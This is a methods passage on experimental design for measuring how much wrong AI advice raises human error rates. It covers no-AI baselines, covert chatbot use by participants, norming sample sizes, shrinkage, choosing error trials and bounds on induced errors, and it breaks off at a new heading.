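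Asking people how confident they are may change how often they choose to answer without AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films and let them decline to answer. Without AI, participants declined 36% and 44% of the questions in the first two studies. In the next study, which also asked how confident they were, they declined only 17%. The researchers suspected that the confidence question had encouraged guessing, so they dropped it, and the figure rose to 32%. These were separate samples, so the evidence is only suggestive, but an experimenter can avoid the problem by asking the same questions of the groups with and without AI.

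Payment had a less consistent effect. In one study, Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and correct answers without AI rose from 28% to 33%. In the next two studies, payment made no real difference to unaided accuracy. Paying only the unaided group for accuracy could overstate the harm.

Aided and unaided participants should also be allowed the same tools. If only the unaided participants may search the web, the search results will usually raise the baseline and exaggerate the harm. Searching can also expose unaided participants to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, and that people in a control group may use commercial chatbots outside the test sessions.

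An "I don't know" option needs particular care, because AI advice can change how often people use it. In Marcoccia and colleagues' third study, with no money at stake, participants without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly and declined 32%. Participants who could ask for AI advice, which was wrong, answered 11% correctly and declined 2%. If these are all shares of the same six questions, the first group answered 40% wrong and the second 87%, and the size of the harm depends on how the experimenter scores a declined question.

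| Scoring | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong answers count as errors | 40% | 87% | 47 points |
| Wrong answers and refusals both count as errors | 72% | 89% | 17 points |

The 47 points are the increase in wrong answers, and the 17 points are the drop in right answers. Most of the increase in wrong answers came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. The difference between declining and answering wrongly matters in a hospital, where a doctor who says "I don't know" may order another test.

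Either both groups or neither should be allowed to decline to answer. If only the unaided group can decline, it will give fewer wrong answers, so counting only wrong answers overstates the harm from the AI's advice. Counting refusals as errors understates the harm instead, because the aided participants have to guess and sometimes guess correctly.

### Secret chatbot use

Participants who are supposed to work alone may ask a chatbot. This can happen in a norming study, a no-aid group or an unaided block, or when participants give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. It is easiest when people take part online at home.

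Cruces and colleagues offer the most relevant estimate of AI use among people meant to work without it, since they measured it in the no-AI group of a randomised experiment. Between September and November 2025, they told participants not to use outside help, recorded when anyone left the page, and saved the text of the answers every minute. In the no-AI group, 31% left the page during the task. The researchers suspected 13% of the group of using AI, either because their answers contained direct signs of it, such as pieces of a chatbot conversation, or because they had left the page and their text had suddenly grown.

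Estimates from the platforms where researchers recruit paid participants vary widely. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined typing data from 928 people on Prolific, one of these platforms, between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers they had apparently not typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, flagged 8% of participants in a short survey on Prolific in the summer of 2025. They flagged 83.7% in the same survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform. The samples were small, about 50 people each, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

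Other figures measure slightly different things. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted text, which people can also do for innocent reasons. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added other safeguards, 4.7% tried to do so. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used chatbots for open-ended questions.

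The lowest figure comes from a study reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not written by a human, compared with 16% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study, which looked for software completing whole surveys rather than people who read the questions, ask a chatbot for an answer and click on it.

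Most of these methods look for pasted or suspiciously fluent text, but many overreliance experiments ask people to choose between two options. A participant can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot on their phone and click on its answer. Xu and Malkin found that recording when people leave the page missed many suspected chatbot users and wrongly flagged many other people. The true rate of chatbot use in multiple-choice tasks is therefore largely unknown.

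The effect on the baseline depends on whether the chatbot gets the case right. Suppose a share u of the unaided group follows a chatbot and is otherwise like the rest, and p is the true no-aid accuracy. Then:

measured accuracy = (1 − u) × p + u, if the chatbot is right

measured accuracy = (1 − u) × p, if the chatbot is wrong

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 40% of people would be wrong on their own and 55% are wrong after bad advice, so the true excess error rate is 15 percentage points. It assumes that nobody in the aided group secretly uses a second chatbot.

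| Secret users in the no-aid group | Measured harm if their chatbot is right | Measured harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 5% | 17 points | 12 points |
| 13% | 20 points | 7 points |
| 34% | 29 points | −5 points |

If the experimenter planted the errors, outside chatbots will often give the right answer to participants who secretly use one, and the harm will look too large. If the errors are real mistakes by a popular model, those participants may well get the same wrong answer, and the harm will look too small. In the bottom row, bad advice even seems to help.

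Secret AI use can raise the baseline on some questions and lower it on others in the same experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got nearly all of their film questions wrong. They also tried three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Participants who secretly used those models would have lowered the baseline on the hardest question and raised it on most of the others.

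Cruces and colleagues call their estimates conservative because secret use of AI improved the results of the group meant to work without it, which made the assistant look less helpful. In an experiment with planted errors, the same behaviour exaggerates the damage from the AI's wrong advice, so the estimates would not be conservative.

People in the aided group can cheat too. If 13% of both groups follow an outside chatbot instead of their own judgment or the study's advice, the measured harm shrinks from 15 points to 13, whether the outside chatbot is right or wrong. Equal cheating thus distorts the measurement less, but the two groups may not cheat equally. In the Argentine experiment, 19% of participants with the assistant left the page, compared with 31% of those without it.

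People who secretly use a chatbot may also differ from other participants. In the Prolific typing data, suspected cheaters outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current chatbots could easily answer that question, so the researchers think some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Such participants lower the baseline even on questions a chatbot would answer correctly.

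No safeguard is fully reliable. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, many of the answers were useless. Testing people in person makes cheating harder, and Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* did this for most of its first study. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, 359 of that study's participants came to a laboratory and 81 took part online.

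Experimenters who have to work online can run every case through the popular chatbots beforehand to see whether secret chatbot use would raise or lower each baseline. The formula above then gives a range of plausible corrections. Experimenters should fix any rule for excluding suspected chatbot users in advance and apply it equally to both groups, since removing people from only one group undoes the random assignment. The rule also has to be strict enough to catch likely chatbot use. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 48 participants pasted text at least once, but the rule excluded only people who pasted into every text field, so it removed none of them.

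### How many people a baseline needs

If n people answer a case independently and a share p of them get it right, the standard error of that share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. At 80% accuracy it is about 0.09 with 20 people and 0.04 with 90.

| People per case | Standard error at 50% accuracy | At 80% | At 95% |
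|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 8.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 40 | 7.9 points | 6.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 90 | 5.3 points | 4.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 250 | 3.2 points | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |

A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors in each direction. If 20 people try a case and 80% get it right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%, which is too wide a range for choosing cases. With 90 people, the interval is about 72% to 88%, which is enough to separate easy cases from hard ones but not to rank cases that are close together. Getting within 5 points takes about 250 people per case.

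The formula breaks down near 100%. If all 20 people get a case right, it gives a standard error of zero. But the true accuracy could be as low as 86%, since at that rate all 20 would still be right about one time in twenty. If 90 out of 90 are right, the true accuracy could, by the same reasoning, be as low as 97%. An experimenter who wants cases that almost everyone can solve alone therefore needs a large norming sample to be sure the cases are that easy.

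An average over cases needs far fewer people. If 10 cases each get 20 answers, all from different people, the average over the 200 answers has a standard error of only 2.8 points at 80% accuracy. Usually the same people answer several cases, though, and some people are better at the task than others, so their answers are not independent. For m answers per person with a correlation of ρ between them, the standard error grows by the square root of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If 20 people each answer all 10 cases and the correlation is 0.1, it rises to 3.9 points. Getting the same 200 answers from 40 people, with five cases each, brings it down to 3.3. (These figures are for the average on those particular cases. A claim about other cases is less certain.)

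Published no-aid groups differ greatly in how well they can measure the difficulty of individual cases. Marusich and colleagues had about 50 people per condition, each of whom saw 40 of the same 50 cases. That gives about 40 answers per case, enough for a rough estimate of each case's difficulty. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, had a similar number of people without AI, 53, but each saw 30 cases drawn from a pool of 500, or about three answers per case. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for a single case would be 23 percentage points. Their data are still enough to estimate a group average, and they used them to build a statistical model of unaided decisions. But the model predicted those decisions correctly only 67.3% of the time, so it could not replace measuring each case.

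All these calculations assume that each account belongs to a different person. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimates that in two Mechanical Turk studies, between 33% and 56.4% of accounts were probably controlled by people running several at once. If half of the 90 accounts in a norming study only repeated answers that the same people had already given, the estimates would be based on 45 people, and the standard error at 80% accuracy would be 6 points instead of 4.

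## Choosing the error trials and setting their difficulty

An experimenter who can measure unaided performance can choose error trials in six steps:

1. Assemble several times as many candidate cases as the experiment needs.
2. Run a norming study, recording which answer each person chooses and not just whether it is right.
3. Set a range of no-aid accuracy for the error trials and keep the cases that fall inside it.
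4. Choose the wrong answer that the AI will give on each case.
5. Match the error trials to trials with correct advice that are about equally difficult.
6. Test the chosen set on new people.

Candidate cases need right answers that experts agree on. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, built their cases from hospital records of injured children. Two physicians independently judged whether each patient had needed a blood transfusion, and the researchers dropped the four cases on which the physicians disagreed.

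Most candidates will be too hard or too easy. Suppose true no-aid accuracy averages 60% across the candidates, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Only about 15% of them will fall between 75% and 90%, so finding ten error trials in that range takes nearly 70 candidates.

### Correcting the norming figures

Norming figures need correcting before the experimenter applies a cut-off. Suppose 20 people try each of those candidates, and 17 of them (85%) get a particular case right. The best estimate of that case's true accuracy is only about 77%. Cases with a true accuracy of 75% are much more common than cases at 95%, so a case that scores 85% is more likely to be a moderately easy one that scored high by chance than a very easy one that scored low by chance.

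The estimate is a weighted average of the case's own score and the average for all candidates. The weight on the case's own score is the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences in difficulty:

variance of true accuracy = 0.15² = 0.0225

average sampling variance = (0.60 × 0.40 − 0.15²) / 20 = 0.0109

weight = 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0109) = 0.67

estimated true accuracy = 0.60 + 0.67 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.77

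Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls extreme scores towards the average. Shrinkage also raises low scores, so a case that scores 35% has an estimated true accuracy of about 43%.

The calculation requires the standard deviation of true accuracy, which nobody observes directly. The experimenter can estimate it from the norming data. If m is the average score, V is the variance of the scores across cases, and n people try each case:

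variance of true accuracy = (V − m(1 − m)/n) / (1 − 1/n)

More people per case make the correction smaller. The table shows it for a case that scores 85%.

| People per case | Weight on the case's own score | Estimated true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 77% |
| 40 | 0.81 | 80% |
| 90 | 0.90 | 83% |
| 250 | 0.96 | 84% |

Without the correction, an experimenter can blame the AI's advice for errors it didn't cause. Suppose the experimenter picks cases that 85% of people answered correctly in norming, with 20 people per case. The experimenter would expect 15% of people to get them wrong alone, but the true figure is about 23%. Participants who ignored the AI would therefore have an error rate 8 percentage points higher than expected.

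The remedy is to shrink the scores before applying the cut-off, then measure the baseline again on new people. With 20 people per case, a cut-off of 75% means keeping cases that at least 17 people got right, since a raw score of 16 out of 20 (80%) shrinks to an estimate of 73%.

Even a fairly large norming study needs some correction. Jones and colleagues found an average accuracy of 47% on their 30 two-option questions, with half of the questions between 38% and 58%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points. The easiest question was whether someone is more likely to win Powerball or to die on a one-mile drive to buy the ticket. Of the 90 people who answered it, 88% were right, and shrinking that figure toward the average lowers it to about 83%.

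### Putting people and cases on one scale

A case's score also depends on who took part in the norming study. Item response models, which come from educational testing, separate the ability of the people from the difficulty of the cases. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, a person with ability θ gets a case with difficulty d right with probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Someone whose ability equals the case's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting the case right. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher.

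This is useful when people in the norming study answered different cases, because the model can distinguish a hard case from one that happened to go to weaker participants. It can also predict how a different population will do. Treating everyone within each sample as equally able, if 80% of a norming sample solve a case, the model predicts that about 60% of people one unit less able will solve it.

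*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) adds the AI to such a model. It estimates how hard each case is for people from their answers without the AI, and how capable two AI models are on each case from the models' answers without people. The two estimates are separate but can be correlated. A designer could use estimates like these to look for cases where the AI often fails and people usually succeed.

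The Rasch model assumes that more able people do better on every case and that nobody succeeds by guessing. Guessing is a serious problem when a case has only two options. More elaborate models allow for guessing by adding a minimum success rate, but they need more data. A case that tempts knowledgeable people into a particular mistake breaks the first assumption, and an experimenter should usually leave it out.

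### How difficult the cases should be

The lower bound on no-aid accuracy depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. If people do no better than chance, the advice can still turn lucky guesses into errors, but it can't make them abandon something they knew. Suppose a share k of people know the answer and the others guess evenly among L options. Then:

k = (p − 1/L) / (1 − 1/L)

If 60% of people get a two-option case right, correcting for guessing gives an estimate of 20% who know the answer. With four options, the estimate is 47%. Accuracy can also fall well below chance when most people already have the wrong idea before they see any AI advice. Only 19% of Jones and colleagues' norming sample knew that the water level in a pool goes down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water.

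With more than two options, a stricter bound of one half allows the experimenter to say that most people would have been right without the AI. It doesn't follow that most people who accept the wrong advice were harmed by it. In a two-option task, induced errors make up more than half of acceptances only if:

p > 1 / (1 + s)

where s is again the switching rate among people who would be right alone. If a quarter of them switch, no-aid accuracy has to be above 80%. If half of them switch, it has to be above 67%.

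An experimenter can call it unreasonable to accept wrong advice if people can detect the error. If they can't, the case must belong to a recognisable class on which people are more accurate than the AI. With a 90% accurate AI, people would have to be more than 90% accurate on that class, so it may be easier to use a less accurate AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) set the AI's accuracy at 80% in the maze experiments of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* because people in pilot studies had scored 83.5%.

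Error trials also shouldn't be too easy. If everyone sees the answer at once, people may ignore the advice, and an experiment will find no harm even if the same people would follow bad advice on harder cases. Still, people sometimes follow wrong advice on easy cases. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, Liel and Zalmanson gave workers simple, objective tasks with clearly wrong algorithmic recommendations, and workers followed the recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. A later version of this research, *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (2025), suggests that people may comply partly because they see the algorithm as a legitimate authority in their work.

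Research on human groups found something similar. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the group had given the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that people conformed 32% of the time, and more often when the lines were closer in length.

The next table shows how many answers the experiment needs per condition (with and without the AI) at each difficulty level to have an 80% chance of detecting the excess error rate at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes a two-option task, with each answer coming from a different person.

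| No-aid accuracy | Switching rate | Excess error rate | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 12.5 points | 240 |
| 60% | 25% | 15 points | 170 |
| 80% | 25% | 20 points | 80 |
| 95% | 25% | 24 points | 35 |
| 95% | 5% | 5 points | 470 |

Easy cases are the most efficient choice if people still switch to the AI's wrong answer on them, but the least efficient if hardly anyone does. For a two-option experiment on harm from wrong advice, a reasonable starting range is about 75% to 95% accuracy without the AI. A small pilot with the advice turned on can show whether people respond to it at all.

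The experimenter shouldn't use that pilot to pick the cases on which the most people followed the wrong advice. Some of those cases will have ranked highest by chance, so the pilot would exaggerate how much the advice influences people's answers to them. Even if the effects are real, the experimenter would learn little from the chosen cases about how people respond to wrong advice in general.

### Which wrong answer the AI gives

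Suppose that 70% of people answer a four-option question correctly on their own, while 24% choose B, 4% choose C and 2% choose D. If the experimenter makes the AI recommend B and 34% of participants choose it, that is only 10 percentage points more than would have chosen it anyway. If the AI recommends C instead and 34% choose C, the advice has moved about 30% of people.

The acceptance rate is 34% both times. An experimenter who plans to report this rate therefore needs to know how many people choose the AI's particular wrong answer unaided. If the AI makes a common human mistake, many people can be expected to give the same answer without being influenced by the AI. Shaw and Nave's study has this problem because its AI gave wrong answers that people also find intuitive.

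The excess error rate is safer because it subtracts all unaided errors, whichever wrong answer people chose. But the result can still depend on which wrong answer the AI gives. A common mistake may be especially persuasive to people who already half believed it, while hearing it from the AI can't harm people who would have made it anyway.

An unpopular wrong answer makes the AI's influence easier to see, provided the answer is plausible. Participants will reject answers that are unpopular because they are absurd, and may trust the AI less afterwards. To avoid this, the experimenter can ask a separate group to rate how believable each wrong answer is, without telling them which answer is right.

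If the AI has to argue for its answer, it must also be able to keep defending that answer throughout a conversation. In one of Jones and colleagues' questions, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The correct answer for when the jar is half full is day 9, but the AI sometimes had to argue for day 5. It backed down in 54% of those conversations, and this question accounted for nearly half of all the times it backed down. When the AI disagreed with a participant, it won them over 71% of the time if it held its position, but only 8% of the time if it backed down. The researchers dropped this question and five others before their last experiment. They also switched from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which never backed down in 702 conversations.

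Planted errors let the experimenter control all this. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten. Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest. On error trials, the simulated AI failed to recognise that ingredient and named the one with the second most, which was low in carbohydrates. With ordinary explanations, 64% of participants chose the AI's wrong ingredient.

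Without the AI, 49% of participants got the same meals right, so at most 51% could have chosen that wrong ingredient. The advice must therefore account for at least 13 of the 64 percentage points. The true figure is probably much higher, because the unaided errors could have been spread over several ingredients. If every unaided answer had been recorded, the effect could have been estimated instead of only given a lower limit.

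With natural errors, the experimenter has to use the wrong answers the AI actually gives. These are more realistic, but they may coincide with common human mistakes. The experimenter can run the AI on all the candidates, keep the ones it gets wrong, and use the norming data to remove those on which many people make the same mistake. This filtering makes it easier to test whether people resist errors they could have avoided, but the remaining cases no longer represent the AI's usual errors. To estimate how much harm a particular system does in practice, the experimenter should use a random sample of its errors, including those people would have made anyway.

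A task with two options has only one wrong answer, so researchers can't choose which wrong answer the AI gives. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four possible exits partly for this reason. With four exits, someone who guesses agrees with a wrong AI 25% of the time, instead of 50% with two.

### Matching the trials and checking the set

If the AI is wrong mainly on hard cases, participants may learn to distrust it whenever a case looks hard. The experimenter also can't tell whether people treat right and wrong advice differently because of the advice itself or because the cases differ in difficulty.

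If the errors are planted, the experimenter can rotate right and wrong advice across the cases, as with aided and unaided trials. Each case then gets right and wrong advice equally often, so error trials and correct-advice trials are equally difficult on average. If rotation is impractical, the experimenter can pair cases with similar unaided accuracy and toss a coin to decide which one gets the wrong advice.

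Natural errors don't allow this, because the AI is wrong on some cases and right on others. The experimenter can still match error trials with equally hard trials where the advice is correct, but matching on raw norming scores biases the result. Suppose people average 50% on the cases the AI gets wrong and 70% on the cases it gets right, both with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 people per case, the experimenter pairs two cases that each scored 60%. The estimated true accuracy is about 57% for the first and 63% for the second, because each score shrinks towards the average of its own group. The experimenter should therefore shrink the scores in each group separately before matching cases.

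Accuracy is one of several features to match. Vasconcelos and colleagues split the AI's errors about equally among mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants wouldn't notice a pattern. Differences in length, subject matter or picture quality could also reveal the errors.

Finally, the experimenter should try the chosen set on people who took no part in the norming study. If the cases scored 85% in that study, with 20 people per case, a drop to 77% is expected from shrinkage. A much larger drop could mean that the new sample is weaker or the instructions differ. If the experimenter then replaces some cases, the figures for the remaining ones become slightly biased again, so the estimate of harm should still come from a no-aid group in the main experiment.

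### How published experiments chose their cases

Jones and colleagues deliberately wrote questions on which people had low accuracy and low confidence. Average accuracy was 47%, which would make the questions a poor fixed set of error trials for measuring harm. But the researchers already had each participant's own answers to all 30 questions, so they could choose different trials for each person.

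They measured reliance mainly on the last of the five questions that each participant discussed with an adviser, who always argued against the participant's answer. In the first two experiments, they randomly decided whether this would be a question the participant had answered correctly or incorrectly, then picked the question of that kind that the participant was least confident about. Confidence on these questions averaged 21% and 23%. In the third experiment, they picked the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%.

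That change had a large effect. The AI persuaded participants 89% of the time in the second experiment and 44% in the third, counting only those who got no feedback on their answers. Both experiments used GPT-4.5 and psychology students from the same university. In the third, the AI argued only for false answers, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because false answers were about as persuasive as true ones in the second.

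The low-confidence trials show how readily people defer when they are unsure. They are weaker evidence of harm, because many of the right answers were probably little better than guesses. Jones and colleagues allowed for this by calculating how often people would switch by chance, which is (1 − c)/2 for a person whose confidence is c on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance rate on the last question averaged 40% in the first experiment and about 2.8% in the third. In the first experiment, 61% of participants still switched to the answer given by the AI that had been wrong on all four earlier questions, 21 points above chance.

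In the third experiment, every participant started with the right answer, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. The result shows that an AI can talk people out of answers they are very sure of. But it comes from only one unusual question per person, and they would probably have been easier to persuade on most of the other questions they got right.

The fourth experiment removed the difference in confidence between the last question and the earlier ones. For each participant, the researchers took the three questions with the most confident correct answers and the three with the most confident wrong answers, then dropped one of the six at random. Four of the remaining five served as the earlier questions and the fifth came last. Average confidence was 89% on the earlier questions and 90% on the last one, so confidence could no longer explain differences in persuasion between them.

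Jones and colleagues also combined the experiments to see when true arguments have an advantage over false ones. They used each participant's first and last questions, where the AI's past accuracy would not distort the comparison. When participants were 50% confident, the AI was about 1 percentage point more successful when arguing for the truth. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points. The change came mostly from people who had started with the right answer. The AI persuaded an estimated 82% of them at 50% confidence and 60% at 90% confidence. For people who had started with the wrong answer, the estimates were 83% and 77%.

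Researchers who use only cases people are unsure about could therefore conclude that people can't tell good arguments from bad, while researchers who use cases people are sure about could conclude that they sometimes can. Researchers need to measure accuracy as well as confidence, because participants were wrong 45% of the time even when they were at least 90% confident.

Another drawback of choosing trials individually is that some questions come up far more often than others. In the second experiment, 31 of the 127 last questions were about whether both coasts of Ireland are visible from a plane at 30,000 feet. If something about that question made people easy to persuade, it would have affected about a quarter of the main results. An experimenter can limit how often each question appears, but will then sometimes have to use a participant's second or third choice.

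Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, chose hard cases to avoid a ceiling effect, where people do so well alone that help can't improve their results. Participants solved visual puzzles with eight possible answers, and the candidate puzzles included some that most people had failed in an earlier experiment. For each form of AI support, the researchers selected six puzzles the AI got right and four it got wrong, using errors the AI had made itself.

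People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and people with AI help solved 53.5% to 60.5%. The puzzles were well suited to showing that the AI helped, but much less suited to showing harm. When the AI was wrong, participants still found the right answer 16.2% to 37.5% of the time, depending on the form of support. Cohen and colleagues call this error recovery. The range for error recovery includes the unaided 24.6%, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice lowered accuracy. The 24.6% also covers all the puzzles, while a proper baseline would be unaided accuracy on only the ones the AI got wrong.

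It would also be unfair to call these participants unreasonable, because they would have scored 60% by always accepting the AI's answer, far more than they could have achieved alone. The forms of support are hard to compare because they were tested with different puzzles and two different AI models. The recovery rate was lowest with written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and highest with probabilities from a specialised puzzle-solving model, but the differences were not statistically significant, and some of them may have come from the puzzles.

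Vasconcelos and colleagues varied difficulty by using mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. They first tested the mazes on six people, keeping a small maze only if all six solved it and a medium or large maze only if at least one person failed. Six people are too few to sort individual mazes reliably. If 90% of people can solve a maze, all six will solve it 53% of the time, so it would have a roughly even chance of being kept whatever its size.

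When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted wrong suggestions more often on medium mazes than on small ones. The researchers attribute this to the greater effort of checking the answer, which is plausible. But they measured overreliance by the acceptance rate, so some of the increase could come from people who would have picked the same wrong exit without the AI. With four exits, this effect should be fairly small. If only 70% of people could solve a maze alone and the rest spread evenly over the three wrong exits, 10% would choose the AI's exit by chance.

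The comparison of explanations is more reliable. On the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's path was highlighted. Both groups faced mazes of the same difficulty, so mistakes people would have made without the AI should have affected them equally. Highlighting made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, a contrast that testing a single difficulty level would have missed.

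Mastrianni and colleagues put the AI's wrong recommendations on borderline cases so the mistakes would look realistic. Doctors and other medical staff had to decide quickly whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Without AI support, they were right about 55% of the time on these yes-or-no decisions, barely better than chance.

Participants saw a wrong recommendation 71 times, and their final answer was wrong 34 times. This 48% acceptance rate overstates overreliance, because 26 of those 34 answers were already wrong before the recommendation appeared. Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 2 of the 31 cases in which they had first answered correctly. For the other 6 wrong answers, participants responded only after seeing the recommendation, so we can't know what they would have chosen without it. The AI therefore caused at most 8 of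 the 34 wrong answers.

The borderline cases let the researchers show that AI support helps with difficult decisions, since accuracy was higher with information and recommendations than without AI. But harm was hard to measure with these cases, because nearly half of the answers given beforehand were wrong. The low switching rate also may not apply to easier cases or to advice given earlier. The recommendations came at the end of each case, when most participants had already made up their minds.

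## Comparing error rates with and without the AI

Two accuracy figures are enough to calculate the excess error rate. If p is the share of right answers without the AI and q is the share with wrong advice on the same cases, then:

excess error rate = (1 − q) − (1 − p) = p − q

In the earlier example of 100 error trials, the difference is 60% − 45%, or 15 percentage points. Participants don't have to answer before seeing the advice, so experimenters can calculate this difference even when the advice appears together with the case.

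### Induced errors minus avoided errors

Wrong advice can also help people. Someone leaning towards a mistake may see the AI make the same one, notice a flaw in its explanation, and change their mind. On any given case, a person therefore belongs in one of four groups:

| | Right with wrong advice | Wrong with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | Unaffected | Induced error |
| **Wrong alone** | Avoided error | Unaffected |

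Accuracy without the AI (p) counts everyone in the top row, and accuracy with wrong advice (q) counts everyone in the left column. People who are right either way appear in both figures and cancel out, which leaves:

p − q = induced errors − avoided errors

An excess error rate of zero doesn't prove that the advice was harmless. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website where half the users click on something under both the old design and a new one. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. Even unlimited data from an experiment that shows each user one design can't show which happened, because nobody sees what the same user would have done with the other design. Kallus calls the share of people who end up worse off the "fraction negatively affected". For wrong AI advice, this is the share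 of error trials with an induced error.

The two accuracy figures do put limits on that share. Avoided errors can't be negative, so induced errors must be at least p − q. They can't exceed p, because only people who would have been right alone can lose a right answer. They also can't exceed 1 − q, because everyone who makes an induced error ends up wrong. So:

max(0, p − q) ≤ induced errors ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

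If accuracy is 60% without the AI and 45% with its wrong advice, between 15% and 55% of trials have an induced error. The figure is 15% if the wrong advice never helps anyone who would have been wrong alone. Anyone who treats the excess error rate as the share of people harmed assumes this. The assumption resembles the one Straitouri and colleagues needed for their short lists of options. An experiment can refute it but can't confirm it. If people do better on a case with wrong advice than without it, by more than chance, the advice must have helped somebody.

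The upper limit is usually too pessimistic. It is reached only if nobody is right both with and without the advice, or nobody is wrong both times. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) show in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* that the upper limit falls to p(1 − q) if being right without the advice doesn't make a person less likely to be right with it. This assumption is usually reasonable, since people who are good at a task tend to do better in both conditions. In the example, it lowers the upper limit from 55% to 33%.

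The next table assumes that a quarter of the people who would be right alone switch to the wrong advice and that nobody avoids an error.

| Accuracy alone (p) | With wrong advice (q) | Fewest induced errors | Most, if being right alone doesn't hurt | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 15% | 33% | 55% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| 95% | 71% | 24% | 28% | 29% |
| 100% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

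When the excess error rate is positive, the lowest and highest possible rates of induced errors differ by at most 1 − p, the share of people who would be wrong alone. On cases that nearly everyone gets right alone, there are few errors to avoid, so the excess error rate is close to the rate of induced errors whatever one assumes about how many errors were avoided.

### From 80% followed to 14 points of harm

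In Shaw and Nave's first study, people in a laboratory answered seven reasoning problems that, like the sourdough question, each had a tempting wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to work alone and 238 to work with a chatbot on the same page. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, along with a short explanation. Participants could ask it as many questions as they liked or ignore it.

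People working alone were right 45.8% of the time. People with the chatbot were right on 71.0% of the problems where it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% of the problems where it was set to give wrong ones. The excess error rate is therefore 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 points.

The figure that people usually quote is much higher, and it covers only the trials on which participants consulted the chatbot. Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, for example, reports that participants followed the AI 79.8% of the time when it gave them the wrong answer. They consulted it on only 52.8% of the trials where it was set to be wrong. The table shows what happened per 1,000 of those trials.

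| | Per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Participant consulted the chatbot | 528 |
| Participant followed its wrong answer | 421 |
| Final answer was wrong | 685 |
| Wrong answers expected without the chatbot | 542 |
| Additional wrong answers | 143 |

People followed the chatbot's wrong answer 421 times, on about 42% of all these trials. Many would have made a mistake anyway, often the same one. The 143 additional errors are only about a third of those 421 cases, so unless the advice also helped some people avoid errors, about two in three of those who followed it would have been wrong without it.

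The excess error rate of 14.3 points is also less precise than it looks. The standard errors that Shaw and Nave report for the two accuracy figures, 1.7 and 1.6 points, match the formula for independent answers. They would put the excess error rate between about 10 and 19 points, but each person answered several problems, so the answers may not be independent. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.3, the range widens to about 7 to 21 points. The advice still clearly did harm, and a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and problems confirmed this.

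### When people choose whether to ask

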